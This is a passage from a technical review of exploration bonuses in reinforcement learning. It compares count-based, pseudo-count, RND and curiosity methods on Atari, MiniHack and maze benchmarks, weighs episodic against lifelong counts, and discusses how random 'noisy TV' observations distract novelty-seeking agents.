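By 2019, researchers had tested each new bonus with a different learning algorithm, amount of training and set of games. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested the main bonuses in the same agent. They extended the comparison to 60 games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021, first presented at a conference in 2020).

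The agent was Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN that learns from three steps at a time, replays surprising experiences more often and predicts the distribution of returns instead of their average. Every agent trained five times on each game, for 200 million frames each time. The game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking the new one. None of the agents used the mixed Monte Carlo update.

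Taïga and colleagues compared CTS counts, PixelCNN counts, random network distillation (RND) and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards errors in predicting the effects of actions. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*. One baseline explored by taking random actions on a share of steps that fell to 1%, and the bonus agents took these random actions too. The other baseline, noisy networks, explored by adding learned noise to its weights. The table gives average scores on the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as having sparse rewards and being hard to explore.

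| Game | Random actions | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −11 | −2 | −36 | −16 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
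| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

The count bonuses multiplied the score on *Montezuma's Revenge* by about six. On the other six games, neither bonus did better than random actions. These games were considered hard because DQN failed at them, but the later Rainbow agent did not.

Count bonuses also did poorly across the full set of 60 games. By final score, the agent with CTS counts beat the agent with random actions on 18 games and lost on 41. The agent with PixelCNN counts won on 24, lost on 33 and tied on three. Many of these differences are small, but a useful exploration method should not lose more often than it wins. Noisy networks, which have no bonus, beat the agent with random actions on 44 games.

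PixelCNN's advantage over CTS also shrank. It was ahead on 38 of the 60 games by final score, whereas Ostrovski and colleagues had found it ahead on 52 of 57 by maximum score. On *Solaris*, PixelCNN outscored CTS 5,502 to 2,864 with DQN but trailed it 1,252 to 1,623 with Rainbow, so the ranking of the two density models evidently depends on the agent that uses them.

Which agent scores higher can also depend on when training stops. On *Private Eye*, the PixelCNN agent scored more than twice as high as the random-action agent after 100 million frames, but less than half as high after 200 million. With five runs and such unstable scores, the table is poor evidence that any bonus is harmful on that game.

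Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' poor results. The first was that tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* had made the bonuses too strong for other games. When they retuned CTS and RND on five easier games, both still did much better than random actions on *Montezuma's Revenge* but helped little on other games, with a few exceptions. The second was that training had been too short. After a billion frames, scores on most of the hard games had levelled off or fallen, and on *Montezuma's Revenge* only RND had gained from the extra training.

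They suggest that Rainbow may already do some of what a bonus does. An agent that comes across an important event only once can learn from it by replaying it often, without needing a bonus to go back. They did not test this explanation by removing parts of Rainbow.

They also suggest that recent gains on *Montezuma's Revenge* come more from better agents than from better exploration. This fairly describes progress from one paper to the next. After 100 million frames, CTS counts scored 5,119 with Rainbow, compared with 3,439 in the original work, and the newer RND was hardly better than CTS. The bonus still helped, since the same Rainbow agent scored only 780 without one.

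### What later comparisons found

Results with bonuses also depended on programming details. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) implemented eight bonuses and trained agents with each, using the same learning algorithm throughout. In the game *Super Mario Bros.*, RND scored zero unless they rescaled its inputs using the inputs' running mean and spread. Almost every bonus also failed unless they rescaled the bonus itself. In a small grid world with a locked door, their version of RND succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 0% in earlier work.

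In a study by Yuan and colleagues, an agent that had to solve one fixed maze never found the goal without a bonus but sometimes did with one. When the agent trained on 200 different mazes, some of which put the goal near the start, it reached the goal about half the time without a bonus, and none of the bonuses improved on this significantly. Their version of pseudo-counts compares each state with its nearest neighbours in the same episode, so the study did not retest density models.

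Never Give Up, which combines RND with pseudo-counts, was the first method to score in *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-made features. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that a re-implementation earned no reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* in 50 million steps. The original code had not been released, so it is hard to tell whether the method, the new code or the short training caused the failure. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RND failed to learn to drive a car out of a valley, a much simpler task than *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it had done very well.

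*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a more recent controlled comparison, varied the agent's network and the task's rewards as well as the bonus. For one task, which requires the agent to remember a cue, the paper reports ten runs of each combination of six network designs and four reward schemes. The main bonus, E3B, generalises inverse visit counts to continuous features, much as the formula for a linear coin flip network does.

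The bonus raised the scores of agents that were stuck but barely changed the scores of those already succeeding. Some agents without a bonus stayed in a safe area and never received the reward, so they had nothing to learn from. With a bonus, they fell more often but began to solve the task. On a second memory task, the bonus made no difference.

This fits the Atari results. Count bonuses help when an agent would otherwise never see a reward, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In other games, they add a second goal that can interfere with maximizing the game's own reward.

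### Can a game score validate a count?

Less accurate counts did not lead to lower scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which suggests that accurate counts were not the reason for the high scores. RND scored as well as CTS without estimating a count. PixelCNN and the coin flip network also performed alike in that game, although PixelCNN's bonuses were far less accurate when Lobel and colleagues compared them with true counts in a grid.

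Tuning $\beta$ also hides errors in the counts. The best $\beta$ for CTS was 0.05 in the original work and 0.0005 in the benchmark by Taïga and colleagues. Because the bonus is $\beta$ divided by the square root of the count, dividing $\beta$ by 100 has the same effect as multiplying every count by 10,000. A good score after tuning is therefore not evidence that the counts are the right size. At most, it suggests that the agent received larger bonuses in the right places than in the wrong ones.

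A better test is to predict the result in a setting where the count's accuracy should matter. Lobel and colleagues expected counts to handle randomness better than prediction errors do, so they made *Montezuma's Revenge* repeat the agent's previous action more often. The coin flip network then outscored RND. This is some evidence that the count itself helped, though the two methods differ in other ways, including the coin flip network's large memory of past states.

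Researchers can also measure exploration directly, as Bellemare and colleagues did by recording the rooms an agent visited. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares bonuses on several measures of exploration quality. Such measures partly separate exploration from learning, but even a perfect record of rooms visited would not show that the agent's counts were accurate. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the milestones were good guides because the agent's counts were wrong.

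Game scores can therefore justify using a pseudo-count as an exploration bonus in a particular kind of game, but they cannot validate it as a measure of uncertainty. Validating it requires comparing it with true visit counts or with the errors in the agent's estimates, including in states the agent has never visited. An exploring agent that misjudges an unvisited state can visit it and discover the mistake, so the mistake may never show up in its score.

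## Should visits be counted within one episode or over the agent's whole life?

Suppose a delivery robot starts every morning at the same end of a corridor that leads to two rooms, A and B. It has gone down the corridor to A on each of the last thousand mornings and has never entered B. A lifelong count totals visits over the agent's whole experience, so it is 1,000 for the corridor and for A, and 0 for B. An episodic count resets to zero at the start of each episode, here each morning, so it is 0 for all three when the robot sets off.

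If the $n$th visit earns a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$, the lifelong count gives the robot 0.03 for visiting the corridor or A and 1 for visiting B, so it draws the robot to B. But it does little to stop the robot from going back and forth between the corridor and A, because visit 1,002 earns almost as much as visit 1,001. The episodic count gives 1 for the first visit to each place that morning, 0.71 for the second and 0.58 for the third. This discourages going back and forth, but the first visits to A and B earn the same bonus.

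Only the lifelong count tracks missing knowledge. Suppose there is a parcel in room A on 80% of mornings. After the robot has checked the room on 1000 mornings, its estimate of that figure has a typical error of $0.4/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.013$. Resetting the episodic counter overnight doesn't change this error, because it doesn't delete any data. The episodic count tracks coverage, or how much of the building the robot has seen today.

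The episodic and lifelong counts are the same if the robot works in a new building every morning. Visits to yesterday's corridor then give little information about today's, so a proper lifelong count must count each position in each building separately, and all of today's counts start at zero. Whether to reset the count therefore depends partly on which states should share one.

### When the map changes between episodes

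Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, tested both counts in MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games. In one task, the agent has to cross several rooms without touching the lava walls, which end the episode, and the only reward is at the goal. Both bonuses used counts of the agent's positions. The lifelong bonus was $1/\sqrt N$, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode and 0 after that. The game picked a map at random for each episode, and the researchers varied the number of maps it could pick from. The table gives the average reward over five runs.

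| Number of maps | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

When an agent trains on many maps, it has often already visited the coordinates of the current goal on another map, so the lifelong bonus there has run out. Henaff and colleagues argue that a lifelong bonus works if the same counted features have high value on every map, and fails if the high-value features differ between maps.

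The choice of features can reverse the result. When the researchers counted the game's text messages instead of positions, still with a new map every episode, the lifelong bonus scored 0.99 and the episodic bonus 0.59. A message such as "The door opens!" means progress on any map. The episodic scores had a standard deviation of 0.49, about what three successes and two failures would give.

An episodic bonus can also fail on a single fixed map. Suppose several corridors each take a whole episode to walk, and only one ends in a reward. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, so an agent that has settled on the wrong one has no incentive to switch. A lifelong bonus shrinks as the agent revisits the first corridor, which encourages it to try another. On a fixed MiniHack map with many dead ends, the lifelong bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic one 0.10.

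The pattern was similar with image observations. E3B, the episodic bonus from the previous section, explored unfamiliar simulated houses better than random network distillation (RND), while RND did better in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the map never changes. This is weaker evidence about resetting, because resetting is not the only difference between the two methods.

### Multiplying the two

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined an episodic count with a lifelong novelty factor. A network $f$ turns each observation into a vector, and a memory stores the vectors until the episode ends. The network learns by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive observations, which encourages it to ignore whatever the agent cannot influence. The episodic reward for an observation $x_t$ is

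$$r_t^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{c + \sqrt{\hat N(x_t)}}, \qquad \hat N(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + d_i^2/d_m^2}$$

where $\hat N(x_t)$ is the pseudo-count, $d_i$ is the distance from $f(x_t)$ to the $i$th nearest vector in the memory, $d_m^2$ is a running average of the squared distance to the $k$th neighbour, and $\epsilon$ and $c$ are both 0.001. An identical vector adds 1 to the sum, and one at the typical distance $d_m$ adds only about 0.001. With ten neighbours at that distance, the pseudo-count is 0.01 and the reward is 9.9. If one of the ten is identical instead, the pseudo-count is 1.01 and the reward drops to 0.99.

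The lifelong factor comes from RND's copying error, with running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 + \frac{\text{err}(x_t) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

An error two standard deviations above the mean triples the episodic reward, while an average or smaller error leaves it unchanged. Lifelong familiarity therefore never lowers the reward below its episodic value, and the robot still earns that full value for visiting the corridor on the thousand-and-first morning. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wanted this because a familiar place may lead to an unexplored one, and a purely lifelong bonus gives the agent no reason to go back there.

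The drawback is that the bonus never fades. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that a persistent bonus can keep an agent exploring what it already understands and bias its final policy. Never Give Up deals with this by training 32 policies in one network, each giving the bonus a different weight. One policy gives the bonus zero weight, and the reported scores for the 32-policy agent come from that policy.

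The table separates the two parts of the bonus. All five agents use the same base algorithm and trained for 35 billion frames. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Game | No bonus | RND only | Episodic only | Both, one policy | Both, 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 13,300 | 15,600 | 12,400 | 11,000 | 14,100 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 3,000 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
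| Pitfall! | −3.5 | −0.5 | 15,200 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 19,500 | 40,600 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| Solaris | 6,000 | 4,300 | 5,700 | 5,900 | 4,900 |
| Venture | 2,000 | 2,700 | 46 | 876 | 1,700 |

*Montezuma's Revenge* fits the explanation by Henaff and colleagues, since its map is fixed and the lifelong bonus did far better than the episodic one. *Pitfall!* also has a fixed map, but there the episodic bonus did better. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that many of its rooms look alike, so RND gives little reward for finding a new one, and that an on-screen timer keeps making old rooms look new. Because RND used the screen itself and the episodic count used the learned vectors, the comparison can't separate the effect of the count's time scale from the effect of its features.

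Henaff and colleagues also multiplied the two bonuses. In four of their MiniHack settings, including the three where one of the bonuses did badly on its own, the product scored between 0.83 and 0.99. On a wider set of 16 tasks, multiplying E3B by RND clearly improved the median score, but adding them gave no meaningful improvement. This is probably because the lifelong bonus shrinks over training and the episodic one doesn't. If two states are new in the current episode and have lifelong bonuses of 0.1 and 0.01, adding an episodic bonus of 1 gives 1.10 and 1.01, which nearly erases the tenfold difference between them, while multiplying by 1 keeps it.

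Addition can work if the two parts stay on the same scale. *ELEMENT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) rescales each part to between 0 and 1 before adding them. Its rewards measure how spread out the visited states are, but one part still covers the current episode and the other the agent's whole life. With only the episodic part, a simulated four-legged robot kept going in a single direction. With only the lifelong part, it avoided directions it had already taken but did not go far in any direction. With both, it spread outwards in all directions.

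A more principled combination subtracts what the agent would already have learned earlier in the same episode. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that plan by imagining about 15 steps ahead. Imagined visits add no data, so a lifelong bonus does not shrink when the plan returns to the same uncertain junction. An episodic bonus is the same for a familiar place and an uncertain one if both are new to the plan. CIG starts with the disagreement of an ensemble, which reflects lifelong experience, and removes the part that earlier steps of the plan already account for. The equivalent with a table of counts would be to add planned visits to the lifelong count. In one maze task, CIG succeeded about ten times as often as a method that used the same ensemble without the subtraction, though CIG also handles noise differently.

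### Counting clusters over thousands of episodes

Never Give Up empties its memory after each episode because storing every vector would take too much space. Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, keep a fixed number of clusters instead, 50,000 for Atari, each with a centre $m_l$ and a count $c_l$. The pseudo-count of a new vector $e$ is

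$$N(e) = \sum_l (1 + c_l)\,K(m_l, e)$$

where $K$ falls with distance and is zero beyond a typical distance between neighbours. If the nearest cluster is close enough, it absorbs the new vector. For example, a cluster at 2.0 with a count of 3 that absorbs a vector at 2.4 moves to 2.1 and has a count of 4. If no cluster is close, the vector starts a new one with a probability of 5% on Atari, which keeps out most one-off oddities, and otherwise the nearest cluster absorbs it anyway. Each new cluster replaces an old one, usually one with a low count, whose visits go to its nearest neighbour.

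This method, RECODE, uses one memory for both short-term and long-term novelty. Saade and colleagues compared it with an episodic memory alone and with RND alone, using the same base agent. The episodic memory failed to solve *Montezuma's Revenge* and RND failed to solve *Pitfall!*, while RECODE did well on both and was the first method to reach the end screen of *Pitfall!*. This supports the view that RND failed on *Pitfall!* because of its features, not because it counts over the agent's whole life. RECODE also exceeded human performance on six of eight three-dimensional tasks in which objects change shape, colour and position every episode, so a long-term count can still work despite such changes if its features suit the task.

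The clusters last a long time. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a typical one was about two million steps old, or hundreds of episodes. The counts fade much faster, because the algorithm multiplies all of them by 0.999 at each step before adding the new visit. This keeps their total from ever exceeding 1,000, much as a constant step size limits a density model. A cluster's existence shows that the agent has been there, but its count mostly reflects recent visits, so $N(e)$ is nearly the same whether the agent made ten old visits or ten thousand.

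The fading is there because the network that produces the vectors keeps training. Without it, a cluster with a high count could remain in a region where the network no longer places any state. Removing the fading substantially reduced scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*. When the network was trained beforehand and then frozen, the agent did about as well without fading.

### Novelty and ignorance

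Even an exact count measures only novelty, and a state can be new to an agent without being unknown to it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives an example in its alarm task, where the agent must choose at the start between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. The display produces random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. An agent that inspects the machine never sees the active display, but it could generate equally good output itself, so it has nothing to learn from the display even though its count there is zero. An agent that plays with the display never learns for certain that the alarm won't ring, because it could always ring later. Counts within an episode and counts over the agent's whole life both fail here, because both treat the unseen display as unknown.

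The opposite error occurs when the agent has visited a state often but learned little from it, since a count measures only how much data the agent has received. If later training overwrites what a value network had learned about the corridor, the lifelong count stays at 1,000 and the bonus stays small. With an episodic count, the robot does return the next morning, but it would return even if the network had forgotten nothing.

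An episodic count can also overstate what the agent knows about the current episode, because it records a visit whether or not the agent can remember what happened there. In one task from *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, the agent has to find an invisible path, and a wrong step sends it back to the start. The path stays the same until the episode ends, so the agent must remember which steps failed. Adding the E3B bonus raised the success rate from 17% to 63% for one network design, but only from 14% to 17% for an LSTM, a standard network with memory. The success rate of a network with no memory fell from 6% to zero.

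*Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) keeps novelty and competence as separate signals for a robot. Novelty is the RND error relative to its recent average, and competence is the robot's estimate of its future reward. When competence is equally low in a familiar state and a new one, the method adds less randomness to the robot's actions in the familiar state. The reasoning is that more randomness is unlikely to help where the robot knows the situation and still fails.

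To test the novelty signal, Yardımcı trained it on tasks the robot could solve. The signal was then higher for an episode of a task with no successes than for an episode of a solved task in 82 to 84% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Novelty and failure are clearly related, but rewarding novelty did not raise success on the unsolved tasks in the first pair of training runs.

### When the world changes

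A lifelong count becomes stale when the environment changes. Suppose that after the thousandth morning, parcels start to appear in room A on only 20% of mornings. The count still implies an error of about 1.3 percentage points, but the estimate of 80% is now wrong by 60. If the robot keeps averaging all its visits equally, the estimate will take another thousand mornings to fall to 50%. An episodic count avoids this problem if the change happens overnight, but a change at noon makes that morning's count stale too.

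One remedy is to keep trying actions that seem inferior. Amin and colleagues cite work by Sutton from 1990 showing that agents need to do this in changing mazes. Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent does it with a bonus proportional to $\sqrt\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time since the agent last tried the action. Unlike a count bonus, this bonus grows until the agent tries the action again.

Another option is to give old data less weight. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) does this with an algorithm that has a proven limit on lost reward. If the robot reduces the weight of past mornings by 1% a day, its estimate for room A reaches 50% after 69 mornings instead of a thousand. However, the estimate is less accurate when nothing changes, with a typical error of 0.028 instead of 0.013. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) decays the values themselves, including those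 of states the agent has not visited.

Prediction errors can detect some changes that counts miss, because they rise when actions stop having their usual effects. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses them for this purpose. It also notes that some exploration methods keep a table of visits for each episode. In a task that never ends, the table never resets, so the episodic count becomes a lifelong one and becomes outdated in the same way.

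### The count in a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the lifelong count is the relevant one, and it covers all the collected data. Suppose each patient's hospital record is one episode, and 500 patients with the same condition each received a drug once. The episodic count is 1 in every record, but the estimate of the drug's average effect uses 500 observations. A penalty based on episodic counts would be as large for this drug as for one that only a single patient had received. The agent also has no current episode to explore while it learns from the records.

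A dataset's count has the same weaknesses as any other lifelong count. It can be high for a treatment that the network has learned badly, although the agent can train on those records again. It can also be stale, since the 500 observations still produce a small penalty even if the disease has changed since the hospital collected the data.

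## What happens to counts when observations are random?

A noisy TV is an endless source of random observations that keep looking new to a novelty-seeking agent. The name comes from a thought experiment in which an agent exploring a maze finds a television and stays to watch the static. Random observations can keep visit counts low because they give the agent new input even when it stands still. Random transitions don't have this effect because they move the agent unpredictably among states it has seen before.

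Suppose the floor of the four-by-four grid is so slippery that each step takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. After 10,000 steps, the average cell has 625 visits and a bonus of $0.04\beta$, which keeps shrinking. Counts have an advantage here over a bonus for errors in predicting the next cell, which would not shrink because from an inner cell even the best guess is wrong three times in four.

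Visit counts stop being a useful measure of uncertainty when the agent watches a television showing random static. A screen of 100 random black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible pictures, so the agent will almost never see the same one twice. A table with one row per picture then gives each a count of 1, and the agent collects the full exploration bonus for as long as it watches.

### A television with 10,000 pictures

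The floor and the television differ only in degree. Suppose the television picks each picture at random from a set of 10,000. After 10,000 looks, the average picture has come up once. The next picture has a 37% chance of being new, and its average bonus is $0.77\beta$, while an ordinary state with 10,000 visits earns $0.01\beta$. The television's bonus also fades, but it takes 100 million looks to reach $0.01\beta$. Over the first million looks, the agent collects about $186{,}000\beta$ from the television, compared with about $2{,}000\beta$ from an ordinary state over the same number of visits.

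In general, if $M$ pictures are equally likely, the bonus takes $M$ times as many looks to fade as it would with one picture. The slippery floor produces at most 16 pictures, while static produces too many for the bonus ever to fade.

Even a small $M$ can distract an agent with limited time to explore. The display in the alarm task of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* has only four labels. Over 10,000 steps with $\beta = 1$, an agent that inspects the machine almost always sees the label 0 and collects a total bonus of about 200. An agent that plays with the display can collect at least 337, because its visits are spread over more labels. Rewards for surprise have the same fault. The paper proves that a reward equal to the negative log-probability of each observation favours the display in this task for every discount factor below 1.

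### What each estimator does with static

Pseudo-counts don't need exact repeats, so some work much better than a table of visit counts when observations contain random static. Suppose an otherwise unchanging image includes a television of 100 pixels, each randomly set to one of eight shades.

A density model with a frequency table for each pixel soon learns that every shade has a probability of about 1/8. After $n$ observations, one more multiplies the probability of the observed shade by about $1 + 7/n$, where 7 is the number of free probabilities the model must learn for each pixel. For 100 pixels, the prediction gain is therefore about $700/n$ and the pseudo-count about $n/700$. After a million observations, the pseudo-count is 1,428, although no picture has repeated. The bonus is still 26 times that of an ordinary state with a million visits, but it shrinks at the same rate. The bonus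 lasts longer if the television shows random photographs or the model is more flexible, because the model then has more to learn.

This protection depends on the model's steps shrinking as data accumulate. If each probability instead moves a fixed 0.1% of the way towards the latest observation, seeing a picture doubles its probability, and its pseudo-count stays at about 1 forever. An ordinary state that takes up a tenth of the agent's steps has a pseudo-count of about 100. The extra factor that Ostrovski and colleagues apply to PixelCNN's gains doesn't help, because it shrinks every bonus equally, so static still looks newer than the rest of the environment.

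With hashing, the result depends on how coarse the code is. If all pixels in a 52-by-52 frame have a similar range of brightness, 100 random pixels turn the frame's vector by about 8 degrees from one frame to the next. Two frames differ in about 11 bits of a 256-bit SimHash code, and the chance that they share a code is about 1 in 80,000. With a 16-bit code, the chance is about a half. BASS averages brightness over squares of 400 pixels, which cancels most of the static. The average typically varies by about 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and each rounding level is nearly 13 wide, so a square of static produces only a few codes. Photographs would produce many more because they differ in overall brightness.

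When every picture is new, the bonus from successor features stays constant in a table but fades in a network. In a table, each picture starts a new row at zero, and the agent updates that row only once. With a step size of 0.1, the row's norm stops at 0.1 and the bonus is $10\beta$ every time. A network should output the same total for every picture, so it can learn that total without telling the pictures apart. But failing to tell pictures apart can also make an unvisited room look familiar.

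Random observations inflate a coin flip network's bonus only to the extent that the network can memorise their random labels. For 100-pixel pictures, a linear network with one weight per pixel for each coin memorises the labels of the first 100 pictures exactly. After $n$ pictures, where $n$ is more than 100, their average inverse count is $100/n$, which gives a count of about 100 after 10,000 pictures and 10,000 after a million. In both cases, the bonus is ten times that of an ordinary state visited equally often. Deep networks have many more weights and can memorise more.

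### Experiments with unreliable actions

Lobel and colleagues tested how random transitions affect the coin flip network and random network distillation (RND). In their grid, they replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one at increasing probabilities, with ten runs at each. As the noise increased, RND's average return fell faster than the coin flip network's. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they varied the probability that the game repeats the agent's previous action. Over 100 million frames and five runs, agents using the coin flip network collected more reward than those using RND at the higher noise levels.

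Lobel and colleagues attribute the difference to theory, which provides guarantees for counts in random environments but not for prediction errors. But this argument applies best to methods that predict the next state. RND predicts a fixed function of the current state, so unreliable actions add no randomness to its target. How quickly the bonus fades may explain the difference better. An agent needs more attempts to learn what an unreliable action does, and RND's bonus fell faster than $1/\sqrt N$ for frequently visited states in the same grid.

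Neither experiment involved a television, so the results support counts under random transitions but provide no evidence about random observations.

### Experiments with a television

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested random observations using two kinds of noise. State noise is always present, while action-triggered noise appears when the agent takes a particular action.

In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 states, the state noise was a wall of random pixels, and the action-triggered noise was a random photograph that replaced the agent's view whenever it chose to stay idle. The paper's method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards improvement in a model's predictions. Averaged over ten runs, it visited 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method tested in both conditions. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states in the episode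 visited slightly more states.

A second test used a car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of 100 regions that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
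| Distance from earlier states (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 | 35% |
| Learned similarity metric (EME) | 89.2 | 32.5 | 64% |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 39% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60% |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 86% |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but four methods explored more widely than it did when there was no noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain because its coverage had a reported spread of 14.6 points. None of the seven methods estimates a visit count, so these tests show how strongly noise can trap an agent, but not how pseudo-counts would perform.

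Wide coverage isn't always a good sign. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a four-room maze, with a random number added to the agent's observation whenever it was in one room. Dividing the range of this number into intervals increased the number of distinguishable cells from 121 to 371. After 300,000 steps, an agent with RND had visited 91% of the cells, compared with 36% for an agent that learned to reach a single goal with no novelty bonus. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. Without the noise, the goal-seeking agent had the wider coverage, 90% compared with 82%.

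The distracting noise did little harm to the final result, lowering the success rate by about 11% for RND and 8% for the goal-seeking agent. Exact counts over the 371 cells would also have favoured the noisy room, because each position there was split into 11 cells. A position in that room would have earned a bonus about 3.3 times that of a position visited equally often elsewhere.

### Subtracting the noise

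One remedy is to estimate how much of the prediction error is noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, train a network with two outputs, a prediction $\hat\mu$ of the next observation and a variance $\hat\sigma_j^2$ for each of its entries. The bonus is

$$\|s_{t+1} - \hat\mu\|^2 - \eta\sum_j \hat\sigma_j^2$$

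where $\eta$ sets how much to subtract. If a pixel of static has a variance of 0.1 and the network has learned this, the squared error averages 0.1 and the bonus averages zero with $\eta = 1$. A new room still earns a bonus if its errors exceed the predicted variance.

In the main test, an agent explored small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one action did nothing except fill about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer states when this action was available, while the agent with the subtraction was almost unaffected. RND had the same problem as the ordinary agent, although many researchers had assumed it was immune. Its target is deterministic, but each new random observation is another input for which it must learn the target's output. An ensemble avoided the problem in this test.

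The subtraction can also cancel the bonus for a place the network could still learn about, because the network can treat its own errors as noise before it has learned a predictable transition. For each entry, the network minimises the squared error divided by $\hat\sigma^2$, plus $\lambda\log\hat\sigma^2$. For a fixed average error $e$, the minimum is at $\hat\sigma^2 = e/\lambda$. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.1 in the grid worlds, which makes this variance ten times the error. The bonus would then be negative, so they set negative bonuses to zero.

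In the earlier version of this work, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the method may not separate noise from ignorance cleanly, and that its variance estimates become less reliable as the agent moves into unfamiliar territory, where an explorer most needs them. The method also did poorly in the valley, even without noise, so it doesn't work equally well everywhere.

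### Rewarding improvement

Rewarding learning progress, the drop in a model's prediction error, avoids having to estimate the noise. If training lowers the model's average error for a door from 0.8 to 0.4, the reward is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.4 \approx 0.69$. Training doesn't change the average error for static, so its average reward is zero. The error on a single random picture varies by chance, so *Beyond Noisy-TVs* trains a second network to predict the previous model's expected error and compares the current error with that prediction.

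The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the ideal reward is at least proportional to the information gained. This is only a lower bound on the reward, so a large reward doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned much. The method also needs a second network. The method's lower coverage without noise suggests that improvement is then a weaker guide to exploration than novelty.

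Prediction gain is a form of learning progress, so the exploration bonus for random static can fade if it comes from a density model with shrinking step sizes, but not if it comes from a table of visit counts.

### Ignoring what the agent cannot influence

Another remedy is to remove the noise before computing novelty. Never Give Up uses inverse-dynamics features, which tend to leave out a television whose picture changes by itself, because the picture doesn't help infer which action the agent took.

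The remedy fails when the agent holds the remote control. If pressing a button changes the picture, the change reveals which action the agent took, so the features keep it. The fall from 90.9% to 12.8% in the valley shows how severe this failure can be.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a similar trap in an unmodified Atari game, *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places each time the car leaves a maze and returns. An agent with inverse-dynamics features kept leaving and returning and dropping dynamite because it could not predict the results. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it explored less of the maze. Subtracting the estimated noise made the agent explore more, but its score fell.

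Dropping what the agent cannot influence can also remove information it needs. A driver cannot control a traffic light but still needs to know whether it is red or green. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and Altché try to separate noise from novelty with representations learned after the outcome is known. They report state-of-the-art exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge* when the game randomly repeats actions.

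An agent can also explore without seeking new states. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) rewards the agent for errors in its value estimates. Random pictures that don't affect reward need not increase these errors. But random rewards can trap the agent, because they keep producing errors after it has learned their average.

### Is a noisy option worth exploring?

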